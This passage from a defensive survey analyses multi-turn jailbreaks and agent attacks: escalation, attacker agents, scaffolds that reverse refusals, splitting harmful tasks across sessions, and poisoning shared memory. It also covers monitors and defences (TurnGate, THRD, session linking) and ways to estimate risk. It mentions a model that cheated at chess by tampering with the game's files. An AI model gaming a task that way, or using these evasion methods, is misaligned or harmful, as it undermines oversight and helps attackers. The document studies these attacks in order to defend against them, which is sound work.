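| Attacker agent with memory | For | Probably against | Probably against | Sometimes | No | Amplification |
| Refusal reversed by a scaffold | Untested | Untested | Probably for | Yes | Yes | New class not yet shown |
| Session splitting | For on some models | For, by design | Probably for | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably a separate class |
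| User's own persistent memory | Untested | Untested | Probably against | Sometimes | No | Neither yet shown |
| Memory shared between users | No close comparison | For, by design | Probably for | Yes | Yes | Separate class, but often not a jailbreak |

Escalation has the most evidence, but it is still hard to tell whether it is a new kind of exploit. The circuit breakers defence worked well against single-turn attacks but removed only about 16% of Crescendo's success on Llama 3 8B. That gap could be due to a new kind of exploit, or the defence may have missed misleading context in general, whether it arrives in one message or ten. The second explanation is plausible because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that pasting the whole conversation into one message hardly changed their readings of the model's internal state. A better test would train the defence on long single prompts with the same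 context and then check whether multi-turn escalation still works.

The attacker agent is an easier case. Remembering its failures can make an agent more successful, but the target receives only the resulting messages. The same messages would have the same effect if a person typed them, so a repair that stopped the agent would also stop the person. The agent might then find other wording that works, but this would show that the repair was incomplete, not that the agent had discovered a new flaw.

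A reversed refusal combines an old weakness, the model's tendency to comply when asked again, with a design fault in the scaffold, which automatically asks again after a refusal. A developer could fix the scaffold without retraining the model by ending the run when the model refuses, so the fault would probably count as a separate flaw under the CVE programme's rule. *A Survey on Agentic Security* attributes the higher success rate of attacks on coding agents to overturned refusals, but the JAWS-Bench logs show only that such reversals happen.

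Session splitting has the strongest case for being a separate kind of exploit under the repair test. Training a model to refuse forbidden requests more firmly doesn't help when the request is a textbook question it should answer. Safety classifiers labelled nearly all the parts of split tasks harmless, and they were arguably correct. The flaw is in applying a rule to one session at a time when the harm comes from the sessions combined. Session splitting counts as separate only in comparison with other jailbreaks, and only for tasks that divide cleanly. The idea is old, since database researchers showed in the 1970s that someone could combine permitted queries to work out a protected record.

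A note in a user's own memory, like the fraudster's false claim of permission, may do no more than save retyping.

Memory shared by several users is different because one user's text can affect another user's session. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, the MINJA attack got malicious records into memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries, and the full attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. Better refusal training might not help, since the stored records don't have to contain a forbidden request, but keeping each user's memory separate should stop the attack from reaching other users. By Mia and colleagues' definition, the attack is a jailbreak only if the planted text also gets past an explicit safety policy. It resembles an older attack in which a website stores one visitor's malicious script and runs it in another visitor's browser.

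Of the 25 benchmark papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, only one tests persistent memory.

### A threat of its own, or a shorter attack plus search

The verdict on escalation bears on a wider disagreement about whether multi-turn jailbreaks should be a separate category. *SoK* argues that they are "an interaction-level threat model in its own right". The harmful goal may not appear in any single message, so checking messages one by one can miss it. On some models, reordering the earlier questions without adding or removing any also changed the success rate, which extra attempts alone can't explain.

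Part of this case depends on how the survey chose its attacks. It required at least two queries with replies, or several coordinated sessions. It excluded single prompts that contain an invented dialogue, and attacks that researchers condense into one request beforehand. These limits are sensible for a survey of conversations, but they leave out the attacks that would best show whether a conversation is necessary. Even within these limits, some attacks were hard to classify. Two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the 45 methods. They disagreed mainly about whether the attacker changed strategy during the attack or in preparation, and whether a defender would need to link the attack's branches.

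Wei and colleagues, however, showed that about half the messages in a successful attack are enough to repeat it. The extra history can even make an attack less likely to succeed. When they restarted failed X-Teaming attacks from the most promising point, the success rate across six models rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points with the full history up to that point, and by 17.4 with only the messages needed to return to it.

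They found something similar when training an attacker model. The original method, TROJail, credits every message in a successful conversation for the result. When they reduced the credit for messages that weren't needed in a replay, the attacker's success rate rose by an average of 6.9 points across nine combinations of target model and test set. If those early messages were essential to getting the target to comply, giving them less credit should have made the attacker worse.

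But successful five-turn attacks needed two or three messages on average. Most of the effort also goes into searching, so a defence that makes searching harder can be effective whatever the underlying flaw.

A goal spread over several messages is a problem for anyone building a monitor, regardless of why the model complies. But "multi-turn" seems a poor name for a class of exploit, because it describes how the attack arrives. It would probably be better to distinguish attacks that surround a forbidden request with misleading context, in one message or many, from attacks that keep the parts of a forbidden task separate.

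### Where public schemes put these cases

None of the main public schemes separates new exploits from amplified old ones. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, had a single entry for jailbreaks of language models in its late 2025 version. Escalation and messages written by an attacker agent both fit under that entry, since the catalogue doesn't divide jailbreaks by number of turns. Poisoned memory comes under a separate technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning. Session splitting and refusals reversed by a scaffold have no obvious entry.

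OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes Memory and Context Poisoning. Escalation against an agent could count as Agent Goal Hijack, and the resulting actions as Tool Misuse and Exploitation. The list describes what can go wrong with an organisation's own agents, so an attacker's agent doesn't fit naturally. Session splitting also fits poorly, because the agent does what its user asks in each session and so hasn't been hijacked.

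These lists help an organisation check that it hasn't forgotten a type of risk. The presence or absence of a separate entry doesn't prove whether there is a separate flaw.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* comes closer to answering the question by sorting threats by origin. Inherited threats exist in the base model and carry over unchanged, amplified threats become more effective because of the scaffold, and agent-native threats have no counterpart in a standalone model. The survey classes 50.5% of threats as agent-native and 41.4% as inherited or amplified, with 8.1% hard to classify. Among jailbreaks, 20 of 25 were inherited or amplified, whereas 23 of 36 prompt injections were agent-native.

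These figures describe the research literature, not how often attacks happen. The survey also classifies cases by a slightly different criterion from the repair test. In one system it covers, agents spread the goal of a scam phone call over harmless-looking subtasks and conversational turns, which cut refusal rates from 84–100% to 17–32%. The survey counts this as amplification because the weakness already existed in the base model. Under the repair test it might belong to a separate class, because making the model refuse the whole task more reliably may not make it refuse the subtasks. The survey's agent-native group also includes a failure that involved no attacker, in which a model cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files.

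### The UK cyber agency's judgement

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) officially classed a rise in AI-driven attacks as amplification of old exploits. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) described a rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that developers originally built for legitimate security testing. The three officials wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They also wrote that the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run.

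The two statements are consistent because the agents mostly run tools that attackers already had, and the scaffold makes it easy to keep deciding which to run next. This can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In HPTSA, a team of hacking agents described in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, removing the coordination between agents cut the success rate on a single attempt by a factor of 13.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection vulnerability. That particular vulnerability may have been unknown until then, but SQL injection is a catalogued type of weakness (CWE-89), and the repair is the same as after a human attack.

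The NCSC was judging weaknesses in the victims' systems, so its verdict doesn't show whether the attackers used a new kind of jailbreak to get the language models' help. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that many attackers use older models with safeguards that are easy to overcome. When the model resists, Loui said, they "just start a new session and try, try again", which is a restart in the attack loop.

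The verdict also rests on attacks that somebody noticed. The frameworks are easy to detect because they generate a lot of traffic, but the officials warned that future versions may be quieter. The NCSC had also expected this result, writing in an earlier forecast for the period to 2027 that AI would improve existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". Both points are reasons to keep checking the verdict, though neither shows that it is wrong.

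A week later NCSC sounded more alarmed, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The following day, Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. This is consistent with the November verdict, because a model can become far better at exploiting known weaknesses. An organisation that takes a month to install security updates may have been reasonably safe when attackers needed two months to exploit a flaw, but it is not safe when they need only an afternoon.

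### Disclosure, repair and priorities

Someone who finds a flaw in a scaffold can disclose it like any other software flaw, by telling the developer privately, allowing time for a repair and then publishing the details with a CVE number. A jailbreak has no comparable point at which the repair is complete. One successful transcript is weak evidence, since the same messages might fail on the next nine attempts. A developer needs the success rate, the model version, the judge and the budget, and a replay that shows which messages matter would be even more useful. If the attack seems to be a new class, the finder should tell several developers at once, because one company's repair leaves other companies' models exposed.

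Amplification needs different handling because the tool itself is the hazard. Researchers can publish how much cheaper or faster an attack has become without releasing the agent that carries it out. Defenders need those figures to decide, for example, how many attempts to allow each account. The frameworks in the NCSC's warning began as testing software, so a tool's legitimate purpose offers only limited protection against misuse once the tool is public.

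Misclassifying an exploit can lead to the wrong fix. A team that treats every transcript from an attacker agent as a new flaw may train its model against each one while the agent generates more. If the team treats session splitting as an ordinary jailbreak, it may train the model to refuse the harmless parts, which would mostly inconvenience students and programmers.

Novelty is also a bad guide to urgency. Suppose people try a new exploit ten times a year and it works 80% of the time, while agents try an old one 10,000 times a year and it works 2% of the time. The new exploit succeeds 8 times and the old one 200 times. Unless each success with the new exploit does at least 25 times as much damage, the old one should come first. The NCSC's advice on the autumn attacks follows the same reasoning, since the officials judged that established security practice could prevent nearly everything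 they had seen.

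## Safeguards that look beyond the single message

Developers can have a safeguard examine a whole session, or several sessions linked by account or content, instead of one message at a time. This can reveal more attacks, but it costs more to run, and linking sessions requires the provider to keep more personal data.

### What each scope covers

According to *SoK*, a provider can usually see escalation and changes of strategy within a single session, but can see parallel attempts and split tasks only by examining related conversations together. The costs and privacy effects in the table follow from how each kind of safeguard works.

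| Scope | Attacks it can reveal | Main cost | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | Open requests, and any step of a longer attack that looks harmful alone | A short check per message | Small, because the check needs no stored history |
| One session | Escalation, misleading context, retries in the same chat | Repeated checks of a growing text | Modest, because the model already receives the full history |
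| Linked sessions | Restarts, parallel attempts, tasks split between sessions | Storage, matching and investigation | Large, because the provider has to keep records and connect them |

A session-level safeguard can act before the conversation ends. *SoK* suggests updating the risk estimate after each turn and acting once it reaches a set threshold. Tests should therefore report both whether a safeguard detects an attack and how early.

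Checks on single turns can stop some multi-turn attacks. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied two single-turn defences, PROACT and SAGE, separately to each turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5 7B. Either defence reduced the success rate of Tempest, an attack that explores several branches of a conversation at once, from 84% to 90% down to less than 5%. X-Teaming still succeeded 64% to 86% of the time against the same defences. How much of a conversation a defender needs to check therefore depends on how much the individual messages reveal, and an attack with many branches may still contain messages that look harmful alone. SAGE also refused 61% of the harmless questions in a separate test, so some of its success came from refusing too much.

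### Training on whole conversations

The target model receives the whole session at every turn, so training it to recognise gradual attacks requires no separate monitor. This training could also fix the weakness that let Crescendo past the circuit breakers defence, which was trained only on single exchanges.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes a training method that starts from successful attacks. It marks the last turn, where the model gives the forbidden answer, and the earlier turns that made this answer possible. The researchers write a safer reply for each kind of turn and train the model to prefer it. Training on both kinds reduced the success of multi-turn and single-turn attacks more than training without the earlier turns.

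The earlier turns are also the hardest to train on, because an honest user may ask the same questions. The paper measures usefulness by accuracy on capability tests, which would not show whether the model had become more likely to treat students and researchers as possible attackers.

A developer can instead train a second model to watch the conversation. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) introduces STREAM, a moderator trained on human-labelled dialogues to warn the target model about hidden malicious intent. STREAM reduced attack success by 51.2% with little effect on capability, and developers can attach it to different models without retraining them. But the target model still writes the reply, so it can respond badly even when the warning is correct.

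*TRACE* (2026) extends this approach by also choosing the response. Its model picks out cues from the dialogue, scores two hypotheses about it, and selects a matching action. This allows responses between full help and refusal, which matters when most suspicious conversations turn out to be harmless.

### Checking each reply before the user receives it

A student and an attacker might ask the same series of chemistry questions. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, argue that a monitor should therefore also examine the answers, and should step in when they add up to enough information to cause harm. Their monitor, TurnGate, receives the conversation so far, the new message and the model's draft reply. It then passes the draft or replaces it with a refusal. The right turn to block is

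t* = min { t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

Here x_t is the conversation up to turn t, including the draft reply, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve g with the information in x_t. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite and the monitor should never block. Blocking before t* withholds material that was still safe, and blocking after t* is too late.

Shen and colleagues built TurnGate from Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. They used an automated attacker to produce 8,000 harmful dialogues about chemistry and cyber security, and collected 8,000 harmless ones with similar technical language. The table shows results, as percentages, on dialogues held back from training.

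| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, blocked at t* | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.3 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.2, full dialogue | 82.6 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 64.8 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 41.2 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 17.7 |

Llama Guard received the full dialogue and the draft reply but missed almost every attack. Showing a safeguard more of the conversation therefore achieves little unless its developers also train it to recognise how harmful information builds up across messages.

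TurnGate missed 17.7% of the harmful dialogues and interrupted 16.6% of the harmless ones. It would probably interrupt fewer harmless dialogues in ordinary use, since Shen and colleagues chose ones that resemble attacks. About half of TurnGate's blocks on harmful dialogues came too early. An early block still stops the attacker, but a tendency to block early can also cut off honest users.

TurnGate also worked less well on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful dialogues about cyber security, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cyber security. On harmful chemistry dialogues, the cyber security version missed 41.2% and the chemistry version missed 11.8%.

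Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against an attacker that adapted to its blocks. The attacker succeeded on 26% of goals with the smallest budget and just under 68% with the largest, which allowed five times as many rounds. Five independent tries with a 26% chance each would succeed at least once 78% of the time, so extra attempts alone could explain the increase. TurnGate still did better than the other monitors in this test, but the attacker used the same method that had generated the training data, and TurnGate helped less against a different method.

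This kind of monitor must wait for a complete draft, so the user can't watch the reply appear word by word. Shen and colleagues describe TurnGate's own processing time as negligible, but Sun and colleagues point out that holding back generated text delays the first words the user sees.

### How far ahead the training has to look

TurnGate's training gives a reward for each decision to pass or block. In the original method, the credit for a decision also includes every later reward in the conversation. Wei and colleagues tested whether those later rewards matter by counting only the next K turns:

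A_i^(K) = r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_min(i+K, T)

Here r_i is the reward at turn i, T is the last turn, and A_i^(K) is the credit for the decision at turn i. With K = 0, only the current turn's reward counts.

At TurnGate's original decision threshold, longer windows generally gave better results. When Wei and colleagues chose the best threshold for each version on separate data, the differences almost disappeared. Across all window lengths, the combined score for safety and usefulness had a standard deviation of 0.16%. The version trained only on current rewards did nearly as well as the one trained on the rest of the conversation.

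Every version received the whole dialogue when making a decision, so this result concerns the training signal, not how much of the dialogue each version saw. The reward at each turn already depended on whether that turn was t*, which the researchers had determined from the full attack, and this probably explains why later rewards added so little. A developer with good labels for individual turns may gain more from adjusting the threshold than from a more complex training method.

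### Letting evidence of risk accumulate

THRD, the defence that Ma and colleagues built, requires no training. It prompts a language model to give the current message a risk score R_i from 1 to 5, to judge whether the conversation is escalating, and to judge whether the model's last reply might help someone do harm. It then combines the three judgements:

F_i = R_i + (1 − (R_i − 1)/4) · √(αh² + βr²)

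The values h and r come from the previous turn's judgements of the history and the reply. Each is zero if the judgement was "no problem" and a fixed positive number otherwise, and α and β are weights. The multiplier in brackets falls from 1 to 0 as R_i rises from 1 to 5, so a suspicious history counts most when the latest message looks harmless.

For example, suppose the current message scores 2 and the square root comes to 2. The total is 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. THRD answers normally up to a total of 2, answers with safety restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. The message would get a normal answer on its own but gets a restricted one because of the conversation's history. If the total has not fallen over three consecutive turns, THRD adds a penalty, which here would lead to a refusal. After one refusal, it refuses every later message in the conversation.

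Ma and colleagues tested THRD on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. It cut the success rates of X-Teaming and Tempest from 73–100% without a defence to 0.2–4.0%. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can look dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama.

In a test of X-Teaming against Llama, the attack succeeded 1.6% of the time with the full THRD system, 26.1% without its check on the history, and 5.2% without its lasting refusal. Shuffling the earlier turns in a Tempest test raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, so THRD seems to rely more on what those turns contain than on their order.

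The XSTest figures don't capture the main drawback of a lasting refusal, because XSTest uses single questions. If 1% of harmless messages triggered a refusal, independently of each other, THRD would cut off about 10% of ten-message conversations. Ma and colleagues accept that this may be too strict for a general-purpose assistant. THRD also took about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card. Because it judges each reply only after sending it, a harmful reply can still reach the user.

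X-Teaming and Tempest both adapt to the target's replies, but Ma and colleagues did not test an attack designed against THRD, and they warn that such an attack might do better. THRD's low rates also don't show that it is stronger than TurnGate, because TurnGate was tested with a different attacker, target models and budget.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) objects to methods like THRD that reduce a conversation to one risk score. The problem is clearest when the score is an average, since four turns that score 1 and one that scores 5 average only 1.8. The paper instead proposes four gates, any of which can block. Three check the message before the model answers, and the fourth checks the reply. This keeps a strong warning from one gate from being averaged away, but false alarms add up. If each gate wrongly stopped 1% of harmless turns independently, together they would stop about 4%.

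*D-Judge* instead interferes with the attacker's search. It rewrites the target's replies so that they keep their meaning but get misleading scores from the attacker's judge, which leads the attacker to refine its messages in the wrong direction. This lowered the success of multi-turn attacks on HarmBench without hurting performance on harmless benchmarks. Because the method doesn't refuse requests, it avoids the usual trade-off with false refusals. But it should help much less against a person who reads the replies, because they still contain the same information.

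### Refusals, instructions and permissions in agents

Saha and colleagues found coding agents reversing their refusals in later steps. They recommend keeping a refusal in force through planning and tool use and recording why anyone overrides it, but they did not test this. The closest measurement is of the effect of THRD's lasting refusal in a chatbot.

The scaffold could record the refusal separately from the conversation and disable the agent's tools until a person restores them. The developer would have to decide how much to disable. If the shop's assistant refuses to export customer records, it may still have a legitimate delivery to trace. Stopping the whole run is easy to enforce but also ends the delivery trace, while blocking only the export requires the scaffold to recognise the same request in different words.

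Saha and colleagues tested a simpler measure, a short safety instruction in the agent's system prompt. It told the agent to examine the request and then the workspace files before starting, and to refuse if either suggested harm. They ran this on the multi-file projects in JAWS-Bench, with one model from each of five developers.

Compliance fell by about 19 to 43 percentage points for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B. Mistral Large had the largest drop, from 75% to roughly 32%. Qwen3 235B, which had complied with 89% of the tasks, hardly changed. The instruction takes little effort to add, so it is worth trying, but a developer can't assume that a result from one model applies to another. The test also used only malicious projects, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would stop legitimate security work.

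Permission checks don't depend on the model's judgement. Saha and colleagues recommend treating code execution as a privileged action, with checks beforehand and limits on network access. In the online shop, the scaffold could automatically allow order lookups and refunds of up to £20, but require an employee to approve larger refunds. A customer who persuaded the model to give a larger refund would still need that approval. These checks also need little of the conversation, so they have little effect on privacy.

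But a check on one tool call has the same narrow scope as a filter on one message. Twenty refunds of £20 would each pass unless the scaffold also tracks the account's total. Human approval can catch more, but it takes staff time and delays honest customers. Permission checks are therefore much better at limiting actions that are dangerous in themselves than at preventing harm that results from a series of ordinary steps.

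### Linking a user's sessions

OpenAI has reported on people who used language models at each stage of fraudulent job applications, from the cover letter to the interview answers. Each request looked like one from an ordinary job seeker. Brown and colleagues use this case to argue that providers need to examine a user's history across sessions.

They first tested Llama Guard on individual prompts and measured its AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

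Their session-linking defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts from across all sessions. Whenever a new prompt arrives, a classifier checks the whole collection to determine whether to flag the user. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the retrained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, compared with judging prompts separately. The larger model presumably gained more because it was better at connecting related prompts. False alarms increased considerably when harmful prompts made up only a small share of a user's traffic.

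The defence requires only one extra model call per prompt and far less storage than keeping full histories. It may still compromise privacy, because the prompts it keeps may include a worried patient's questions about poisons or a journalist's questions about malware. It also depends on each user having a stable account.

*TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence that works without user identities but requires the provider to search everyone's earlier requests. It compares the apparent intent of each new request with these earlier ones, and links those that seem to belong to the same task. It outperformed the three methods the paper compared it with, including a monitor of recent requests that wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic.

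### The limits of linking accounts

Sun and colleagues also worked out how many honest requests a service has to refuse when it can't tell who is combining its answers elsewhere. In their simplest case, the attacker gets one attempt and each request looks like an honest user's. The lowest attack success rate that any defence can achieve is then

max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the average number of honest requests the service blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one test, 91 harmful tasks needed 365 parts, and honest users also requested each part once. Blocking one part stops a task, so D is 91. Stopping every attack would mean refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%, and halving the attacks' success rate would mean refusing about 12.5%.

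Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including a version of TwinGate. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None reliably stopped the split tasks within those limits. The tasks all involved programming and divided cleanly, so the result doesn't apply to every jailbreak.

A defence is more likely to work when honest users have lasting, recognisable accounts, because a provider can then be more careful with unfamiliar accounts without much inconvenience to everyone else. This advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying at no cost. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks exclude people who have no suitable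 documents, and may discourage others from asking about their health or legal problems.

Providers already ban accounts they link to misuse. A ban makes it harder for the attacker to continue, but it can't take back answers the attacker already has. It can also lock out the wrong person, such as the owner of the stolen API key in Anthropic's 2026 report.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let π be the share of conversations that are malicious, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

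sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million conversations, 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so about 1 alarm in 106 is correct. If an employee spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 840 hours.

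Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than raising the detector's sensitivity, since even at 100% sensitivity only 1 alarm in 101 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 harmless conversations. Researchers can't establish such a low rate with a few thousand test dialogues, so a provider has to measure it on its own ordinary traffic.

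A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second detector with the same accuracy examined every alarm, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. Two models that read the same text will probably share many mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Linking sessions can have a similar effect. Suppose each account has 100 conversations, three of which are malicious if the account belongs to an attacker. An overall rate of 1 malicious conversation in 100,000 then means that about 1 account in 3,000 belongs to an attacker. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least three alarms, about two-thirds of its investigations will be of real attackers, provided the detector's errors are independent. The provider would need to store only each account's alarm count, not its conversations.

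A chemistry teacher or a security tester may set off the same detector every week for the same harmless reason, so three alarms on such an account are much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. A single alarm might justify a more cautious answer or a second check, but a provider should have other evidence before it bans someone, and should offer a way to appeal.

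## Assessing the risk of a deployed agent

An attack success rate is only one part of a risk assessment. Anyone who deploys an agent also has to estimate how many people will attack it, what a jailbroken agent could do, how often a safeguard or an employee would step in, and how bad the result would be.

### Five factors

One way to estimate the expected harm over a year is to multiply five factors:

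R = N · c · a · (1 − s) · L

N is the number of attempts, where one attempt covers everything a single attacker does within a realistic budget, including retries and restarts. In each attempt, c is the chance that the agent complies at some point, a is the chance that compliance leads to a completed harmful action, and s is the chance that a person or a safeguard stops the action in time. L is the average loss when nothing stops it.

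An assessor should estimate the chance of each step using only the cases that passed the previous step, because otherwise the overall estimate counts the same obstacle twice. In the empty workspace of JAWS-Bench, for example, agents complied with 56% of malicious tasks and produced harmful code that ran in 28% of all malicious tasks. The chance that an agent produces harmful code that runs, once it has complied, is therefore about 50%. An assessor who used 28% for that step would count the refusals twice.

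What "in time" means depends on the harm. The online shop can often reverse a refund within a few days, but it can't recall customer records once an agent has emailed them to a stranger.

### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Suppose the shop uses one model first as a chatbot and later as an agent with a refund tool, and an attacker wants a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The chatbot can only write a message approving the refund, which the attacker must then persuade an employee to honor, but the agent can issue the refund itself. The numbers in the table are invented.

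| Factor | Chatbot | Agent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2× |
| Model complies within ten messages (c) | 10% | 15% | 1.5× |
| Compliance leads to a refund (a) | 2% | 80% | 40× |
| Nobody stops the refund in time (1 − s) | 50% | 75% | 1.5× |
| Loss per refund (L) | £50 | £100 | 2× |
| Expected loss per year (R) | £50 | £18,000 | 360× |

The refund tool matters most here. The change in a alone would raise the expected loss from £50 to £2,000, while the change in c alone would raise it to £75. Most research on scaffolds measures c.

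The same arithmetic helps in choosing a remedy. If employees had to approve refunds and rejected nine out of ten improper ones, *a* would fall to 8% and the agent's expected loss to £1,800. Retraining the model until it complied no more often than the chatbot would reduce the loss only to £12,000.

For other goals, the tools may add little risk. An attacker who wants written instructions for something dangerous gets the same text from a chatbot, and whether that text leads to harm depends mostly on the attacker's skill and equipment.

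The average loss can also hide the rare, very large losses that matter most. If 999 successful attacks cost £100 each and one costs £1 million, the average is about £1,100, which is far from the actual loss in every case. An assessor should estimate the chance of very large losses separately.

Estimates like this are rough. If each of the five factors could be off twofold, the result could be off 32-fold, though about fivefold is more typical if the errors are independent. That is often accurate enough to choose between two designs, but it's a weak basis for predicting next year's losses.

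### Attackers choose the weakest configuration

Suppose the shop offers its agent on its website, in an app and by email, again with invented numbers.

| Channel | Agent complies | Compliance leads to a refund | Attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| App | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Email | 35% | 80% | 28% |
| Average | 15% | 40% | 10% |

Multiplying the average chance of compliance by the average chance of a refund gives 6%, but the true average is 10%. The product is too low because the email agent is worse on both counts. In general,

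average(c · a) = average(c) · average(a) + cov(c, a)

where the covariance, cov(c, a), is positive if the channels that comply more often also tend to complete more of the harmful actions. Here it is 4 percentage points.

Even the 10% figure holds only if attackers spread their attempts evenly across the three channels. Once they learn that email works best, their success rate approaches 28%, nearly five times the first estimate. Improving the website and the app would then do almost nothing to lower it. Fixing the email agent would lower it a lot, but only because the next-weakest channel is much harder to attack.

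Results can differ even more between a developer's own settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a setting called Daybreak Blue for vetted security professionals. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a software flaw is real, with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

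If 1% of accounts had this access, the average would be about 3.3%, and a defender could not use it to judge the danger of a stolen Daybreak account. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model and continues to monitor them.

Leaving out a system prompt can also weaken a model's defences. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the API without a system prompt. An attacker with API access can omit those instructions, so the results without them are the relevant ones for that attacker.

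### What a test has to state

A test result is useful for this kind of estimate only if the reader knows which factors it covers and under what conditions.

| Factor | What the test should state |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Turns, retries, restarts and accounts allowed; what the attacker can see; the judge and its error rate; success at several budgets |
| Completion | Exact scaffold, tools and permissions; length of the run; whether testers executed the outputs and checked the results |
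| Stopping | Which filters, human approvals and account bans were active, and how early they acted |
| Attempts and severity | Usually outside the test, so the assessor needs incident records and a list of everything the tools can reach |

Testers need to report the attack success rate for several attempt budgets, because two agents with the same rate after ten attempts can have very different rates after a hundred. The difference depends on whether repeated attempts keep succeeding on the same goals or succeed on new ones.

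A tester who runs only published attacks, each as its inventors designed it, may underestimate what a competent attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack that outperformed both on 19 of 21 target models.

To judge a safeguard, a tester also needs to measure attack success without it. Mia and colleagues recommend measuring how much a defence adds to the model's own refusals. If a filter reduces attack success from 6% to 5%, the low rate is mostly due to the model's refusals, and an operator who switches to a cheaper model may lose that protection.

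A risk assessment should include the length of a run because agents make more mistakes when they have more to do. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on personal agents, which run on Astra. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate breach of the agent's authority increased from 8.6% to 19.7%. The test involved no attacker, and none of the breaches was severe.

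### What developers report

OpenAI tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. The first test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model refused.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
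| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber security | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the attackers designed the prompts to work on older models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so memorising attacks can't explain the whole result. But Astra still failed on 8.5% of the cyber security prompts, even though a fixed prompt doesn't adapt to the model it is attacking.

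The second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. This measure is strict and suits a patient attacker. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

The test description doesn't give the number of turns per attempt. OpenAI ran both tests without its production safeguards and scored only the model's responses, so the results are evidence about c but not about a or s. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that results from the same kind of multi-turn test vary more at large budgets, partly because the grader also has to be right every time.

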